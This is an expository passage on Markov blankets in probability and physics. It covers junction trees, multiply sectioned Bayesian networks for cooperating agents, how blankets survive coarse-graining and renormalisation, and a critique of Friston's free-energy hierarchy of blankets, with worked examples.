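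With outer blankets, the system's side also includes its neighbours. If A and A′ touch, A's side contains a member of A′, which is not in the second side of A′. The separations then cross whenever some variable outside both systems is in the exterior of either. On this account, two touching cells in a larger world can share a tree if their boundaries are their membranes, but not if they are the layers just outside the membranes.

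Systems that cross as sets are harder to accommodate. In the ring of six, {2,3} has the blanket {1,4} and {3,4} has the blanket {2,5}, and these boundaries cross. The intersection of the two systems, {3}, has the blanket {2,4}, and their union, {2,3,4}, has the blanket {1,5}. These new boundaries cross neither the original ones nor each other. *Connectivity and tree structure in finite graphs* (2011) establishes this for crossing separations in general. A modeller who insists on a hierarchy could keep the intersection, the union and one of the two original systems. By the bound on blanket sizes, the blankets of the intersection and the union have a combined size no larger than that of the original two.

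Another option is to use only the two-variable separations that cross no other two-variable separation. Bourneuf and Planken describe a tree built this way, due to the mathematician W. T. Tutte, for graphs that stay connected when any single variable is removed. Its regions are rings, single lines, or pieces that no two variables can separate. In the ring of six, every two-variable separator crosses another, so the tree has one region, the whole ring. This avoids an arbitrary choice but leaves the ring with no internal boundaries. The method doesn't extend directly to separators of three variables, for which mathematicians needed a different notion of separation.

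*Canonical graph decompositions via local separations* (2025) allows the regions to form any graph instead of only a tree, so a ring of variables can have a ring of regions. But in a ring, the overlap between two neighbouring regions doesn't separate anything by itself, because the variables on either side of it are still connected the other way around the ring.

### Choosing a family of boundaries

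We can count the ways to choose non-crossing boundaries using *chordal* graphs, in which every ring of more than three variables has a line across it. Adding lines to a graph until it is chordal gives a *triangulation*, which is minimal if no smaller selection of the added lines would have made the graph chordal.

Parra and Scheffler (1994), in *How to Use the Minimal Separators of a Graph*, proved that the minimal triangulations of a graph correspond one to one to its maximal families of non-crossing minimal separators. A family is maximal when every minimal separator outside it crosses at least one member. Adding a line between every two variables in each separator of the family produces the corresponding triangulation. These lines eliminate every minimal separator that crossed a member of the family, because no set can separate two variables joined by a line. The minimal separators of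 the new graph are exactly those in the family.

The ring of four has two such families, {1,3} alone and {2,4} alone, which correspond to adding the line 1–3 or the line 2–4. The ring of six has nine minimal separators, one for each pair of non-adjacent variables. Choosing a maximal family means drawing three non-crossing diagonals of a hexagon, which can be done in 14 ways. A ring of twenty has more than 477 million maximal families.

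A triangulation has all the original lines, so any distribution that fits the original graph also fits the triangulation. The tree therefore implies no false independences, but it can omit true ones. With the line 1–3 added, the ring of four no longer shows that 1 and 3 are independent given {2,4}, although they still are.

Carmeli and colleagues connect the theorem to trees by showing that the minimal triangulations also correspond to the trees of regions that cannot be improved by removing or splitting a region. A graph can have exponentially many minimal separators, but a non-crossing family always has fewer members than there are variables. Finding the tree whose largest region is as small as possible is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Carmeli and colleagues' algorithm instead lists the possible trees one after another, so users can pick one that suits their purpose.

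### When overlapping regions are consistent

Regions may overlap in such a tree. For example, the regions {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,4} cover a four-variable chain. Neighbouring regions cross as sets, but their overlaps, {2} and {3}, do not cross as separators. The *running intersection* property makes a tree of regions usable. It means that if two regions share a variable, every region on the path between them also contains it. A tree with this property is a *junction tree*.

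In a junction tree, each overlap screens off its two sides, provided that the joint distribution is a product of factors that each involve variables from a single region. Take the link between regions R and R′, with overlap S, and let L and M be all the variables found in regions on each side of the link. A variable in both L and M occurs in a region on each side, so by running intersection it also occurs in R and R′, and hence in S. Every factor comes from a region on one side or the other. The distribution is therefore a product f(L)g(M) whose two factors share only S, and once S is known,

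$$(L \setminus S) \perp (M \setminus S) \mid S.$$

This argument doesn't need a positive distribution.

Repeating it at every link gives the factorisation that makes these graphs important in statistics, as *Sampling decomposable graphs using a Markov chain on junction trees* (2011) explains. For the chain it is

$$p(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4) = \frac{p(x_1,x_2)\,p(x_2,x_3)\,p(x_3,x_4)}{p(x_2)\,p(x_3)}.$$

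The denominator prevents the overlaps from being counted twice. If three people each supply a distribution for one region, and neighbours agree on the distribution of the variable they share, the formula can also combine them into a joint distribution that matches all three.

The cover {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,1} has no junction tree, because whichever region we put in the middle, the two regions at the ends share a variable that the middle one lacks. Agreement on the overlaps therefore no longer guarantees that a joint distribution exists. For example, suppose each of three people claims that the two coins in their region are fair and always show opposite faces. They agree that every coin is fair, but three coins cannot all show different faces, so no joint distribution matches all three claims.

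Merging the regions into {1,2,3} repairs this cover but removes all the internal boundaries. For the ring of four, with the regions {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4} and {4,1}, merging them in pairs into {1,2,3} and {1,3,4} is enough, which corresponds to adding the line 1–3. In general, *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) proves that the largest fully connected sets in a graph have a junction tree exactly when the graph is chordal.

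### Agents that share only their boundaries

Computer scientists have applied these principles in a working design called a *multiply sectioned Bayesian network*, in which several agents each hold a Bayesian network for part of a domain, and their parts overlap. Xiang and Lesser's *On the Role of Multiply Sectioned Bayesian Networks to Cooperative Multiagent Systems* describes a piece of digital equipment with five components from different designers and one monitoring agent per component. Each agent knows its own component and some of the devices that connect it to others. When two logic gates broke, each agent could observe only three or four signals, but after two rounds of messages the agents correctly identified both faults. This is one small example, and the design has stronger support from a proof that the agents' conclusions are exact, as if one reasoner had the whole network and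 all the observations.

The agents form a junction tree and send messages only about the variables they share with their neighbours. In the equipment, five pairs of agents share variables, and three of these pairs form a loop. The tree can omit one link of the loop because the third agent contains every variable that the two unlinked agents share.

Not every loop can be opened in this way. Xiang and Lesser consider three agents with the domains {a,b}, {a,c} and {b,c,d}, where a influences b and c, which together influence d. This is the triangle again, with d attached. For example, suppose a is one of three equally likely orders to two workers: "both stop", "both go" or "each toss a coin". Then b and c are the workers' actions, and d records whether they did the same thing.

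Suppose the agent with {b,c,d} learns only that the workers did different things, so the order must have been to toss coins. The agent can send one neighbour a message about b and the other a message about c, but each worker, taken alone, is still equally likely to have stopped or gone. The agent would send the same two messages if the workers had done the same thing, although the probability of the coin order should then fall from 1/3 to 1/5. The messages leave out the relation between b and c because no overlap contains both variables. Xiang and Lesser prove that this problem is general. Even in positive distributions, infinitely many different beliefs of the agent with {b,c,d} produce the same pair of messages but require different conclusions about a, so no scheme for exchanging such messages can always be right.

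One remedy is to add c to the domain {a,b}. Its overlap with {b,c,d} is then {b,c}, which separates a from d. However, an agent must now learn about a variable that was previously outside its domain.

Because the networks have arrows, shared variables must meet a further condition. Suppose only one agent knows about smoke, only another knows about the battery, and they share only the alarm. The alarm is a common effect of the smoke and the battery, so it does not screen off the two sides from each other. Xiang and Jensen (2013), in *Inference in Multiply Sectioned Bayesian Networks with Extended Shafer-Shenoy and Lazy Propagation*, state the exact condition for two agents: for each shared variable, one of the agents must have all of that variable's parents. Xiang and Lesser extend this condition to whole trees of agents.

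So a variable private to one agent has its entire Markov blanket in that agent's domain. Its parents and children are there because no other agent's network contains an arrow to or from it. Its children's other parents are there too, because some agent must have all the parents of each child, and only this agent has the private variable. But if many of these variables are unobservable, the agents may need a blanket of observable ones. *Probabilistic Reasoning in Dynamic Multiagent Systems* notes that such a blanket can spread across every agent's network. The paper presents an algorithm for finding one without revealing how the individual networks are built.

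Xiang and Lesser derive the design from five commitments. The agents hold exact probabilities, communicate only their beliefs about small sets of shared variables, and use the simplest organisation that works. Each agent represents its domain by a diagram of arrows without directed loops. The agents also agree on initial probabilities for the shared variables, for instance by pooling their probabilities as if each came from a sample of data. Xiang and Lesser show that any system that meets all five commitments must be a multiply sectioned Bayesian network or something equivalent.

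Some of these commitments are easier to give up than others. The preference for simplicity only rules out loops in which one overlap is contained in all the others, and some of those loops could be kept with some loss of efficiency. Other kinds of graph could replace the directed ones. The assumption of honesty is harder to drop, since the agents accept each other's messages as true. The ban on directed loops also excludes feedback between two components unless the model represents them at successive times, an extension that Xiang and Lesser propose but do not carry out.

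## What happens to a blanket when the description is coarsened

In the hierarchies described so far, a larger system is a larger set of the same variables. Scientists seldom describe large systems that way. A physiologist characterises a tissue by its temperature, its pressure and a few concentrations, and ignores the positions of the molecules. Friston's hierarchy of blankets likewise alternates between grouping states and reducing each group to a few summary states. Replacing many variables with fewer that summarise them is called *coarse-graining*. The formulas for unions and intersections do not cover it, because they apply to sets of the original variables, and a summary such as an average is not one of those variables.

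### Summarising the interior or the exterior

Suppose B screens the interior A off from the exterior E, and we replace A and E by summaries A′ = f(A) and E′ = g(E). The probability of a pair of summary values is the sum of the probabilities of all the detailed values that produce it, so

$$p(a', e' \mid b) = \sum_{a:\,f(a)=a'}\ \sum_{e:\,g(e)=e'} p(a \mid b)\,p(e \mid b) = p(a' \mid b)\,p(e' \mid b).$$

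B therefore screens the summaries off from each other too, whatever the functions f and g are. Constantinou and Dawid (2015) prove this for continuous variables as well in *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference*. Their rules imply that A and B together are independent of E given B, so a summary of the interior can also depend on the blanket. For example, a cell's total electric charge can include the charge on its membrane. But the result doesn't apply to an average over a patch of tissue that straddles the membrane, because that average depends on both the interior and the exterior.

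Summarizing the two sides can still hide a dependence between them, so a coarse description can appear to have blankets that the detailed one lacks. For example, climate scientists often reduce the temperatures over a stretch of ocean to their strongest pattern of variation. Ninad, Wahl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* that if two regions affect each other only through their second-strongest patterns, the summaries will not show the link.

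### Summarising the blanket

Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be two blanket variables, independent and each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. One variable inside the system and one outside it both depend on $b_1$:

$$a = b_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad e = b_1 + \text{noise},$$

where the two noise terms are independent and have variance 1. Given $b_1$ and $b_2$, only the noise is left, so a and e are independent and their partial correlation is 0.

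Now suppose the coarse description includes only the average $m = (b_1 + b_2)/2$. The average has variance 1/2 and its covariance with $b_1$ is 1/2, so knowing it reduces the variance of $b_1$ from 1 to

$$1 - \frac{(1/2)^2}{1/2} = \frac12.$$

The remaining uncertainty about $b_1$ affects both a and e. Given m, their covariance is 1/2 and each has variance 1/2 + 1 = 3/2, so their partial correlation is 1/3. The information they share given m, called their *conditional mutual information*, is $-\tfrac12 \log_2(1 - \tfrac19)$, or about 0.085 bits. It is zero exactly when m screens a and e off from each other.

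Without any conditioning, a and e have a correlation of 1/2 and share about 0.21 bits, so the average still blocks roughly three fifths of their shared information. It blocks much less when the blanket is larger. With n blanket variables of this kind, the partial correlation given their average is (n − 1)/(2n − 1). For a hundred variables this is 0.497, almost the original 1/2.

Conditioning on an average can even create dependence. Suppose a depends on $b_1$ as before but e depends on $b_2$ instead. Then a and e are independent without any blanket. Given the average, however, a high $b_1$ implies a low $b_2$, so a and e have a partial correlation of −1/3. The same thing happens with the alarm, whose two possible causes become dependent once its state is known. Using the average as a blanket here is therefore worse than using no blanket.

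Total cholesterol is a practical example of the problem. Many studies calculate it by adding together the two main kinds of cholesterol in blood, LDL and HDL. As Ninad and colleagues recount, raising the total can make heart disease more or less likely, depending on which kind goes up. If a diet affected heart disease only through LDL and HDL, knowing both levels would screen the disease off from the diet, but knowing only the total would not, because two people with the same total could have different mixtures, and their diets would be evidence about which mixture each had.

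### What a summary of the blanket has to keep

The average would have worked if a had depended on the average itself, as in $a = m + \text{noise}$. Given m, only the noise in a would remain unknown, and nothing outside the system could help predict it. In general, the summary must keep all of the blanket's information about *one* of the two sides.

To prove this, let S be a summary of B that keeps all of its information about the interior. This means that $A \perp B \mid S$. The blanket also gives $A \perp E \mid B$, and adding S behind the bar changes nothing, because S is a function of B. So we have

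$$A \perp B \mid S \qquad \text{and} \qquad A \perp E \mid S, B,$$

and contraction combines them into $A \perp B, E \mid S$. In particular, $A \perp E \mid S$. The same argument works if S keeps all of the blanket's information about the exterior instead. It does not require a positive distribution.

Statisticians call such a summary a *sufficient statistic*. Constantinou and Dawid give the textbook example of several independent counts that follow a Poisson distribution with the same unknown mean. Once the total is known, the separate counts give no further information about the mean. Suppose each receptor on a cell counts passing molecules at the same average rate, set by the concentration outside. The total count can then replace the separate counts as the blanket between the concentration and the cell's interior, no matter how the interior uses the separate counts. If the concentration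 differs between the front and back of the cell, one total is no longer enough, but separate totals for the front and back would be.

When a summary loses some information about both sides, the smaller loss limits the damage. Writing $I(A;E \mid S)$ for the conditional mutual information, we have

$$I(A;E \mid S) \le I(A;B,E \mid S) = I(A;B \mid S) + I(A;E \mid B,S) = I(A;B \mid S).$$

The last step holds because B is a blanket. The right-hand side is the information about the interior that the summary discards, and the same bound holds with interior and exterior swapped. In the Gaussian example, taking the average discards roughly 0.29 bits of information about each side and results in 0.085 bits of dependence between them.

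A coarsened blanket still separates the two sides if it keeps all the original blanket's information about one of them. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a depends only on $b_1$, e depends only on $b_2$, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are independent. Replacing the blanket with a constant then discards all the information about both sides but leaves them independent. The condition is still useful because a modeller can guarantee separation by checking only the simpler side.

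### Dropping variables

The crudest way to coarsen a description is to leave out some variables. If we drop variables from the interior or the exterior, the blanket still separates the variables that remain on each side, by the first result in this section. If we drop blanket variables, other variables may have to take their place.

In the chain of six coins, suppose we drop coins 2, 4 and 6. Coin 3 then matches coin 1 with probability 0.82, coin 5 matches coin 3 with the same probability, and the joint distribution is

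$$p(x_1)\,p(x_3 \mid x_1)\,p(x_5 \mid x_3).$$

The remaining coins form a chain with weaker links. The old blanket of coin 3, {2,4}, has gone, but {1,5} replaces it.

Dropping a variable from an undirected graph by summing over it merges all the factors that contain it into one new factor over its neighbours, which joins those neighbours to each other. Chains are a special case because each variable has at most two neighbours, so dropping one replaces its lines with at most one new line. On a square grid, each variable has four neighbours. If we drop alternate variables, like the black squares of a chessboard, each remaining variable is joined to the four nearest remaining variables, which lie diagonally, and to four more that are two steps away along the rows and columns. Its blanket therefore grows from four variables to eight.

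If we also drop half of the remaining variables, leaving only those with two even coordinates, the graph no longer guarantees any proper blanket. Two remaining variables have a line between them whenever a path joins them through dropped variables alone. The dropped variables now form one connected network that touches every remaining variable, so every pair has a line. Whether distant pairs really affect each other depends on the probabilities.

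Dropping a variable can also create proper blankets where there were none. Chen (2026), in *Renormalization group and long-range conditional mutual information in hierarchical models*, discusses a distribution equivalent to a row of fair coins whose number of tails must be even. No coin has a blanket smaller than the set of all the other coins, because the coins outside any smaller set still carry information about its value once that set is known. If any one coin is left out of the description, the rest are independent, so the empty set is a blanket for each of them.

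### When a coarse model loses its local form

Physicists call repeated coarse-graining *renormalisation* and have studied it for decades. Their standard test case is the Ising model, a grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their four neighbours. The strength of this tendency, J, rises as the temperature falls. A renormalisation step replaces the spins with a smaller set, for example by keeping one in four or by taking a majority vote in each block. Physicists usually assume that the result is another model of the same general kind, with different interactions.

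van Enter, Fernández and Sokal (1992), in *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations*, proved that this assumption can be false. In several cases, no reasonable set of interactions produces the coarse distribution. Their definition of "reasonable" is generous. It allows interactions over any distance and among any number of spins, provided their total strength at each spin is finite.

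Their main example uses a grid of spins and keeps only those whose two coordinates are both even. It completes an argument by the physicist Robert Israel.

1. Fix the remaining spins within a large square in an alternating pattern of up and down. A dropped spin in the square touches either two remaining spins that point in opposite directions, whose effects cancel, or none at all.
2. The dropped spins in the square then behave like an Ising model of their own, with no outside force on them. Summing over those with exactly two dropped neighbours leaves an ordinary square grid with interaction strength $J' = \tfrac12 \log\cosh 2J$.
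3. If J is more than about 1.73 times the critical strength of the original model, this inner model has two stable phases, one mostly up and one mostly down.
4. Just outside the square, set a ring of remaining spins all up. The ring tips the dropped spins into the "up" phase all the way to the centre, however large the square is. A ring of down spins tips them the other way.

The remaining spin at the centre depends on a ring of spins arbitrarily far away, even when we know every remaining spin in between, because the dropped spins carry the ring's influence inward. Four neighbours screened off each spin exactly in the original model, but after coarsening, no layer of fixed thickness is enough for every pattern, even approximately.

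This failure also occurs when spins are combined into blocks instead of dropped. Van Enter and colleagues prove it for averages over blocks of any even width, and for majority votes in some large blocks, such as 7 by 7 on a two-dimensional grid. They have no proof for majority votes in 2 by 2 or 3 by 3 blocks, but they regard the obstacles as technical.

The results are weaker evidence against everyday blankets than they may seem, because the troublesome patterns are improbable and a thick layer might still screen well on average. The coarse model also has reasonable interactions at sufficiently high temperatures, although *Pathological Behavior of Renormalization-Group Maps at High Fields and Above the Transition Temperature* shows that the problem also occurs for some transformations above the critical temperature.

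### Coarse-graining without loss between blocks

The sufficiency condition has a counterpart in renormalisation, where a step is *correlation-preserving* if each block's summary shares as much information with the rest of the system as the whole block did. As Chen explains, this is equivalent to being able to restore the original distribution by adding detail back within each block. Such a step can discard only information about arrangements inside a block that have no bearing on the rest of the system. In a chain, for example, a block affects the rest only through its two end variables, so these are an adequate summary.

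Chen shows that if every block lies entirely within one of three regions, such coarsening steps do not change the conditional mutual information between two of the regions given the third. An exact blanket therefore stays exact, and an imperfect one gets neither better nor worse. This requirement is stricter than preserving the blanket's information about one side, because each block must also keep its information about the rest of the blanket, but a modeller can check it one block at a time.

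One of Chen's models becomes simple under coarse-graining even though screening remains poor at the detailed level. Its spins form groups of three, which themselves form groups of three, and so on. At each level, a group affects the rest only through its majority, and the interactions weaken by a constant factor from one level to the next. Replacing each triple with its majority is therefore correlation-preserving, and it produces exactly the same kind of model with a third as many spins, at a higher temperature. Repeating this step leads towards a system of independent spins, for which screening is trivial.

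Before any coarse-graining, the dependence between two outer regions given the middle one decays slowly as the middle region grows. If the spins of a large system at temperature T are divided into three equal regions of N spins, the outer two share about $1/(2T^2N^{2/\nu})$ units of information given the middle one, where ν controls how fast the interactions weaken with level. When ν is 2, tripling the size of the middle region only divides this information by three, whereas in systems with well-behaved boundaries the dependence falls exponentially with the thickness of the separating layer. The slow decay is consistent with the simple coarse description because a step that summarises all three regions also makes the middle one smaller.

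A second model, more relevant to nested systems, combines the even-tails rule with repeated copies of each spin. Individual spins are then independent given a large region between them, but large regions can remain dependent given a thin region between them. The blanket results for positive distributions do not rule this out, because the noise-free model assigns zero probability to many combinations of values. Chen finds that the pattern persists under weak noise. Good screening between small parts is therefore not evidence that the boundary of a large system screens its inside from its outside.

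### Summaries that evolve by their own rules

A useful coarse description should also allow prediction over time. In a *Markov process*, the next state depends only on the present one, so the present state is a blanket between the past and the future. Summarising the state therefore means summarising a blanket, and the resulting process may not be Markov even if the original was.

Suppose a process has three states, and an observer cannot tell state 1 from state 2 and records both as L. At each step, the process moves to state 3 with probability 0.1 from state 1 and 0.5 from state 2, and otherwise stays put. From state 3, it moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability. Just after entering L, the process has a 30% chance of leaving at the next step. If it stays for one step, it is probably in state 1, and the chance of leaving falls to about 24%. The best prediction therefore depends on how long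 the process has been in L.

A process is *strongly lumpable* if any two states with the same summary have the same probability of moving to each possible summary at the next step. If states 1 and 2 had both led to state 3 with probability 0.3, the summary would have been Markov from any starting distribution. The contraction argument again proves this, because the present summary keeps all of the present state's information about future summaries, which form one of the two sides. A *weakly lumpable* process has a Markov summary only for particular starting distributions. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (Farzulla, 2026) uses strong lumpability as the exact test of whether a model of competing institutions can pass from detailed types to coarser ones.

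Some summaries are not Markov but still need no help from the details. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, call a coarse process Z *informationally closed* with respect to a detailed process X if the past of X predicts the future of Z no better than Z's own past does:

$$I(Z_{\text{past}};\, Z_{\text{future}}) = I(X_{\text{past}};\, Z_{\text{future}}).$$

Given Z's past, the lower-level details add no information about Z's future. For example, when a program computes c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b but not on the particular electrons in the transistors.

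Rosas and colleagues prove that informational closure is equivalent to what they call causal closure. The test for causal closure compares two groupings. The first puts together all detailed histories that imply the same future for Z, and the second does the same using only Z's own histories. Z is causally closed when the two groupings correspond. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across the sciences, explains the result as the ability to control a system at the coarse level without knowing the details. However, Rosas and colleagues say the definition supports conclusions about interventions only if X includes everything relevant.

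They also show how to find closed descriptions by grouping the detailed histories according to the futures they predict, then looking for strongly lumpable groupings of these groups. The closed descriptions form a lattice, ordered from the most detailed to a constant. Unlike the tree in the previous section, the lattice can contain two levels where neither is a summary of the other. Some levels are uninteresting. For example, pure noise that accompanies a process is informationally closed because nothing predicts it.

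A summary can be informationally closed, so that it is separated from its finer details, without separating an inside from an outside the way a blanket does. In the Gaussian example, suppose that at each step $b_1$ and $b_2$ each keep the same fixed fraction of their previous value and add fresh noise. Their average then follows a rule of the same form and is informationally closed. But its whole history contains no information about the difference between $b_1$ and $b_2$, and given that history, a and e still have a partial correlation of 1/3. A membrane's average state may therefore follow a rule of its own and still be a poor blanket.

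### Boundaries that move

Some systems have no blanket of fixed variables to summarise. Consider a model of a beach whose variables are the contents of each patch of sand at each moment. A crab stands on one patch and runs left or right, depending on where a shadow falls. If a set of variables chosen in advance includes both the left and right patches at the next moment, it always contains an empty patch as well as the crab, and if it omits either patch, it sometimes misses the crab. So no fixed set always contains all of the crab and nothing else.

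The same difficulty arises for anything whose movements depend on its surroundings, including almost everything we would call an agent. It does not arise for a barnacle or an object on a known course. Watching which way the crab runs does not remove the difficulty, because a blanket is a property of the probability distribution before we learn the values. If we knew all the values, every set would trivially screen off every other.

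We could instead model the crab's body with its own variables, wherever it is. But we would first have to identify the crab, which is the problem Bruineberg and colleagues raised about using blankets to discover boundaries.

A better reply is that a blanket can be any quantity calculated from the model's variables, not just a subset of them. For the crab, it could be the temperature of its shell and the light falling on its eyes. Each of these is a function of the whole beach, since the patch that matters depends on where the crab is. They could form a blanket even if nobody knew the crab's location. Algorithms that track moving blankets take a related approach and allow each variable's role to change over time.

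Such a blanket may need to include the movement. Suppose the crab is equally likely to run either way, its nervous system stores the direction, and its tracks remain in the sand. If temperature and light are independent of the direction, the memory and the tracks still share one bit of information given both temperature and light. Adding the direction of the run to the blanket removes this dependence.

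This flexibility can leave a blanket's causal role unclear. When a blanket consists of neighbours on a causal graph, the arrows show where influences enter and leave the system. Shell temperature is a function of every patch, so it is not a node on the original graph, and it may not fit into a simpler causal graph of its own. We may know that it screens the crab off from the beach without being able to classify it as sensory or active.

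One remedy is to build a coarse causal model whose interventions match those of the detailed one. Total cholesterol doesn't work as a variable in such a model, because the effect of raising it depends on whether LDL or HDL rises. Checking for a match usually requires experiments or prior knowledge of the detailed causes, which Ninad and colleagues say many sciences lack. They suggest a more modest use of summaries, in which a statistical test on total cholesterol can support a conclusion about LDL and HDL together, without treating the total as a cause.

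## The free energy principle's hierarchy of blankets

Friston's hierarchy combines the two operations described so far, merging systems and summarising them. Its supporters argue that living things must actually have this structure, because nothing can exist as a separate thing without a blanket.

### The argument in five premises

Kirchhoff and colleagues make this argument, and so do Ramstead, Badcock and Friston (2018), in *Answering Schrödinger's question*. It has five premises:

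1. Whatever persists as a distinct thing has a Markov blanket.
2. The parts of a living thing, such as its cells and organs, are distinct things.
3. Parts interact only through their blankets.
4. The blanket states that face outwards form a blanket around the group.
5. The same construction works on groups of groups, at every scale.

Ramstead and colleagues illustrate the hierarchy with an ensemble of cells, each with its surface as a blanket. The interiors never touch, so exchanges between surfaces are enough to describe how the cells organise themselves. These exchanges are sparse, meaning that most cells do not directly affect most others. This sparseness can allow some of the cells to form a distinct organ, with a layer of epithelium as its blanket. Organs then form a body in the same way.

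Kirchhoff and colleagues defend the first premise by pointing out that we can tell the organs of a body apart, so they must exist, and so each must have a blanket. If trivial blankets count, this holds for any set of variables. If the blanket must be proper, the premise is false. Suppose three variables have the equations of motion

$$\dot x_1 = -3x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + \omega_1, \qquad \dot x_2 = -3x_2 + x_1 + x_3 + \omega_2, \qquad \dot x_3 = -3x_3 + x_1 + x_2 + \omega_3,$$

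with independent noise of equal strength in each. They fluctuate around zero for ever, so they persist as well as anything could. But any two of them have a partial correlation of 1/3 given the third, so none has a proper blanket.

A defender could reply that none of the three variables is a *distinct* thing, because they have no Markov blanket. But then the premise defines distinctness, and we can no longer learn anything about cells from it. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (De Vries, 2026), an introduction to the theory for engineers, lists a steady state and a Markov blanket as separate assumptions. This is safer, because the three variables have a steady state without a blanket.

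The second premise is true but weak. By the algebra for nested sets, if an organism has a proper outer blanket, so does every set of variables inside it. That includes the liver, but also half the liver together with one kidney, so having a blanket doesn't mark out organs as the natural parts of a body. Requiring a surface layer is slightly more selective, because a part must also have variables that don't touch anything outside it, but the half-liver and kidney would meet this requirement too.

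The third premise holds by definition. If a state in one cell directly affected another cell, we would have to count it as part of the first cell's surface. We still need evidence that the states we count this way are the ones in the membrane. Kirchhoff and colleagues do not always expect a blanket to match a membrane. They argue that the blanket of the water boatman, an insect that breathes underwater from bubbles trapped in the hairs of its abdomen, includes the bubbles because the insect could not minimise its free energy without them. But an insect can need something that does not screen it off from anything, such as the oxygen in the surrounding water, which refills the bubbles.

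The fourth premise is partly right. In a positive distribution, the surfaces of the members always contain a boundary for the group, as the union formula showed. An organ in Ramstead and colleagues' sense also requires some cells to form a layer that separates other cells from the rest. They expect exchanges between cells to be sparse enough for such a layer, but this sparsity does not follow from each cell having a blanket. If four cells each have a membrane and every membrane touches the other three, each membrane screens its interior from the other cells, but no cell or pair of cells separates the remaining ones from each other.

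The fifth premise requires repeating the construction, which works for sets of variables until the group includes everything and has no exterior. Repetition is less reliable when each group is replaced by a summary, because a summary of a blanket can fail to screen off the interior from the exterior. *Multiscale integration* (Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2019) extends the series from the single cell to an organism together with its niche. Ramstead and colleagues hold that no boundary is privileged and that the relevant one depends on what an investigator wants to explain. This pluralism fits the mathematics well but is harder to reconcile with their claim that biological systems create their own boundaries, since the dynamics also supply a boundary for the half-liver and kidney, and only the investigator's interests exclude it.

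Even if all five premises were true, they would not establish everything Kirchhoff and colleagues want. They say it is meaningful to speak of a blanket around a group only when the group's collective behaviour feeds back on its members, so that the whole minimises free energy, but the premises do not guarantee such feedback. In their conclusion, they also say they have not shown that hierarchies of blankets emerge, even under the right conditions, and that their paper is about what would follow if such hierarchies did emerge. They cite a separate simulation as evidence of emergence.

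### Friston's procedure

*A free energy principle for a particular physics* sets out a mathematical recipe for the hierarchy, and Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues (2020) turn it into an algorithm in *Parcels and particles*. The algorithm starts from the Jacobian matrix J, whose entries give each state's influence on the rate of change of every other state. It then takes the following steps.

1. Pick the state with the strongest coupling to the others as the interior of a new group. The user decides how many closely coupled states to add to it.
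2. Add the interior's blanket in Pearl's sense, treating each influence as an arrow. The interior and blanket together make a *particle*.
3. Repeat with the states that remain. When all of them border on earlier particles, they become particles without an interior.
4. Discard the interiors.
5. Break the activity of each blanket down into patterns that each decay at their own rate, ignoring the other particles. Keep the slow patterns and discard the fast ones.
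6. Treat the slow patterns as the states of the next level, work out how they influence each other, and return to step 1.

The patterns in step 5 are eigenvectors of the part of J that describes how the blanket influences itself. If $b_n$ is the blanket of particle n and the columns of $\xi_n$ are the patterns kept, then the new states and their couplings are

$$x_n' = \xi_n^{-}\, b_n, \qquad J'_{nm} = \xi_n^{-}\, J(b_n, b_m)\, \xi_m,$$

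where $\xi_n^{-}$ converts blanket states into amounts of each pattern.

The result can depend on where the procedure starts. Suppose the six variables of the chain influence their neighbours in both directions, and the couplings are almost equal. If variable 2 is coupled slightly more strongly than the rest, it becomes the first interior. Its blanket is {1,3,4}, because 4 also influences 3, so the first particle is {1,2,3,4}, and 5 and 6 are left over without interiors. If variable 5 is coupled slightly more strongly instead, the first particle is {3,4,5,6}, and 1 and 2 are left over. A tiny change in one coupling can thus move a boundary across the system. Friston and colleagues originally wanted a practical method for dividing up brain images, but the theoretical foundations and the question of uniqueness proved too involved, so they offer their results as a case study.

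Step 4 also discards more than it should. Friston and colleagues justify it by saying that interiors do not contribute to the coupling between particles. They don't contribute directly, but a signal can enter a cell at a receptor, pass through the interior and leave as a secretion. Let s be the receptor, μ the interior and a the secretion, with

$$\dot s = -s + \text{input}, \qquad \dot\mu = s - \mu, \qquad \dot a = \mu - a.$$

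A constant input of 1 eventually brings all three to 1. If we delete μ and keep only the influences within the blanket, the last equation becomes $\dot a = -a$, and the secretion falls to zero whatever the receptor detects from neighbouring cells. To avoid this, we could substitute the interior's settled value, μ = s, which gives $\dot a = s - a$. This works if the interior changes faster than the blanket, but the formula for $J'$ does not include this substitution.

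Discarding the fast patterns also requires assuming that one particle's fast patterns barely affect another's slow patterns. The fast patterns remain at the next level only as random noise, which is harmless if this assumption holds. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* calls this weak coupling the "ensemble assumption" and justifies it for particles that are sufficiently similar. That may be reasonable for a sheet of identical cells, but is less obviously reasonable for an organ with many cell types.

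### One person's brain

Friston and colleagues tried the procedure on functional MRI data from one volunteer, who looked at still or moving dots while the scanner took 360 images, one every 3.22 seconds. They divided the brain into 1,024 small patches and summarised each by its main pattern of variation. They estimated how strongly each patch influenced the others, using a linear model that excluded links longer than 32 mm. Links in the brain almost always run both ways, so they removed a pair of links only when the evidence favoured dropping both directions. This removed nearly 60% of the estimated links.

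Applying the procedure three times reduced the patches to a single particle:

| Level | Particles | States in total | Typical time for activity to decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | about 1 second |
| 2 | 57 | 296 | up to about 10 seconds |
| 3 | 5 | 32 | 5 to 10 seconds |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | about 10 seconds |

The 57 particles were roughly the size of the regions that anatomists distinguish by their cell structure, and the five at the next level resembled lobes. Most of the 57 were symmetrical across the hemispheres, although the model made symmetry more likely by treating matching locations on the left and right as close together.

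Friston and colleagues say that the slowing from one level to the next follows by construction, since step 5 keeps only the slow patterns, so it is not a discovery about the brain. They estimated that decay times grew by a factor of 2.37 per level and the particles' width by a factor of 2.13. They extend this trend to a dinner party for six, at 15.5 metres and 3.22 hours, and to an international conference, at about 300 metres and four days. Ramstead, Hesp and colleagues (2021), in *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle*, likewise describe the cycle of grouping and reduction as running from cells to societies. Four levels within one brain are very little evidence for such a trend.

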